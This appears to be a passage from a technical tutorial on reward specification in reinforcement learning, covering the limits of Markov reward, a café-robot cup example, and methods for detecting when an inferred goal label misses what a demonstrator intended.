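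Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery makes outcomes much more random and that feedback, which used to come at every step, now comes only at the end. Hindsight replay may not help, because the agent does not normally reach the added states. In a test on a grid of 48 squares with a cliff, ordinary Q-learning on the original reward quickly reached a 100% success rate, while four goal-reaching and shortest-path algorithms struggled to match it on the converted task. The cliff's reward of −100 makes this task especially hard to convert. After rescaling, an ordinary step is worth 0.99 and a step at the goal is worth 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the difference changes the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. In another test, on swimming along a river, a goal-reaching algorithm matched or beat Q-learning when the river was long.

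### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The conversion assumes that the task has a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways of describing a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. For each, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

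Suppose a robot serves two tables in turn, using a china or a paper cup at each, and its owner wants the cups to match. If the state records only which table the robot is serving, the value of a policy is the reward for the first cup plus a discounted reward for the second. The two matching policies therefore have the same total value as the two mixed ones, because each total contains every reward once. So the matching policies cannot both be better than the mixed ones.

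Whether a reward can express which policies are acceptable can also depend on how strictly it has to treat those policies alike. Abel and colleagues give a small example in which three of four policies are acceptable. In the café, this would be an owner who allows a paper cup at either table but not at both. If the three acceptable policies must all be optimal, paper must be as good as china at each table, so using paper at both is optimal too. If they only have to be better than the unacceptable one, a small bonus for china is enough, but a robot that maximises this reward will never use paper.

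*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another kind of counterexample from the same work, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no reward can give one a higher value than the other. An owner may care how a robot would behave on the terrace, but if the robot never goes there, that behavior does not affect its return.

A designer can handle matching cups by adding the first table's cup to the state, just as a record of washing had to be added earlier. A designer who doesn't know what to record would have to include the whole history, and with five possible observations per step, there are almost ten million histories of ten steps. For finite environments, Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that none exists. But these algorithms require a description of the task, such as a list of the acceptable policies,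 and a set of demonstrations does not provide such a list.

### Checking whether the label is missing something

A practitioner can start by testing on new tasks as well as new recordings of familiar ones. If the guest sits by the window in all the training recordings, a random sample of them can't be used to tell "by the window" from "where the guest sits", so the test needs recordings with the guest somewhere else. The robot experiments in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* changed the objects and their layout, and checked separately whether the program matched the demonstrator's intent and whether the resulting plan was right, which distinguishes mistakes about the goal from mistakes in planning.

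Replacing the inferred label with the true one also helps to find the cause of a failure. If the robot then succeeds, the inference was at fault. If it still fails, the cause may be the policy or a label that leaves out something important. Training another policy on the full reward for the same task can help to distinguish these. If that policy succeeds, the label is probably the cause. In a related comparison, Wantlin and colleagues had both their own method and forward-backward representations infer the task from only the last state of the demonstration, so that the results mainly reflected differences between the learned policies.

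Changing the dynamics can reveal differences that do not show in ordinary behaviour. Mira and Tom both wanted the cup by the sink, so their demonstrations looked the same until a drying rack blocked that place. The café could block a popular spot, move the laptop or make one route slower, and compare people with the same label. Rolland and colleagues tested inferred rewards in a similar way by changing the wind.

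Existing recordings may also contain pairs that share a label but differ in behaviour. Suppose 40 recordings have the label "tray", and 20 of them include a trip to the tap. If the cup was dirty in those 20 and clean in the others, the label may be adequate, but $h$ has to depend on whether the cup is clean. If the same customers go to the tap every time, whether or not the cup is dirty, the label may need another entry. The trip could also be a habit, so the café should ask those customers before adding the entry. Differences unrelated to the situation or the person are more likely to be noise.

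Bobu and colleagues developed an automatic check for demonstrations that no available goal explains well. They model the probability of a trajectory as proportional to $e^{-\beta C_\theta}$, where $C_\theta$ is the trajectory's cost under hypothesis $\theta$ about the goal. Most methods fix $\beta$, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with $\theta$. A large $\beta$ means the person is acting almost optimally for that hypothesis, and $\beta = 0$ means the actions look random. If $\beta$ is low for every hypothesis, the robot's hypotheses probably don't include what the person wants.

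In the washing example, suppose the robot initially considers $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ equally likely. At $\beta=0$, each route to the tray has a probability of 50%, while at $\beta=1$ the route past the tap has a probability of 1.8%. After seeing that route, the robot gives $\beta=0$ a probability of 97%. It is still certain that the cup belongs on the tray, but it now has a reason to ask the customer about the detour.

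Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations and to physical corrections of a robot arm, and describe the results as promising. They acknowledge that the tasks involved only motion planning with a few possible preferences, and warn that a robot may explain a demonstration fairly well with the wrong goal and treat the rest as noise, especially if it has many goals to choose from. In the extreme case of Monday's guest, the customer carries the cup straight to the window, so the goal "window" fits the recording perfectly and $\beta$ does not reveal the mistake.

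They expect more varied input to help, because eventually no single hypothesis will explain all of it. This works only if the robot assumes that the recordings share a goal. If it infers a separate $z$ for each one, it will label Monday's recording "window" and Tuesday's "door", each with high confidence. To discover that the goal was the guest's seat, the café has to ask one customer to demonstrate the same request with the guest in different places, and record that the request did not change.
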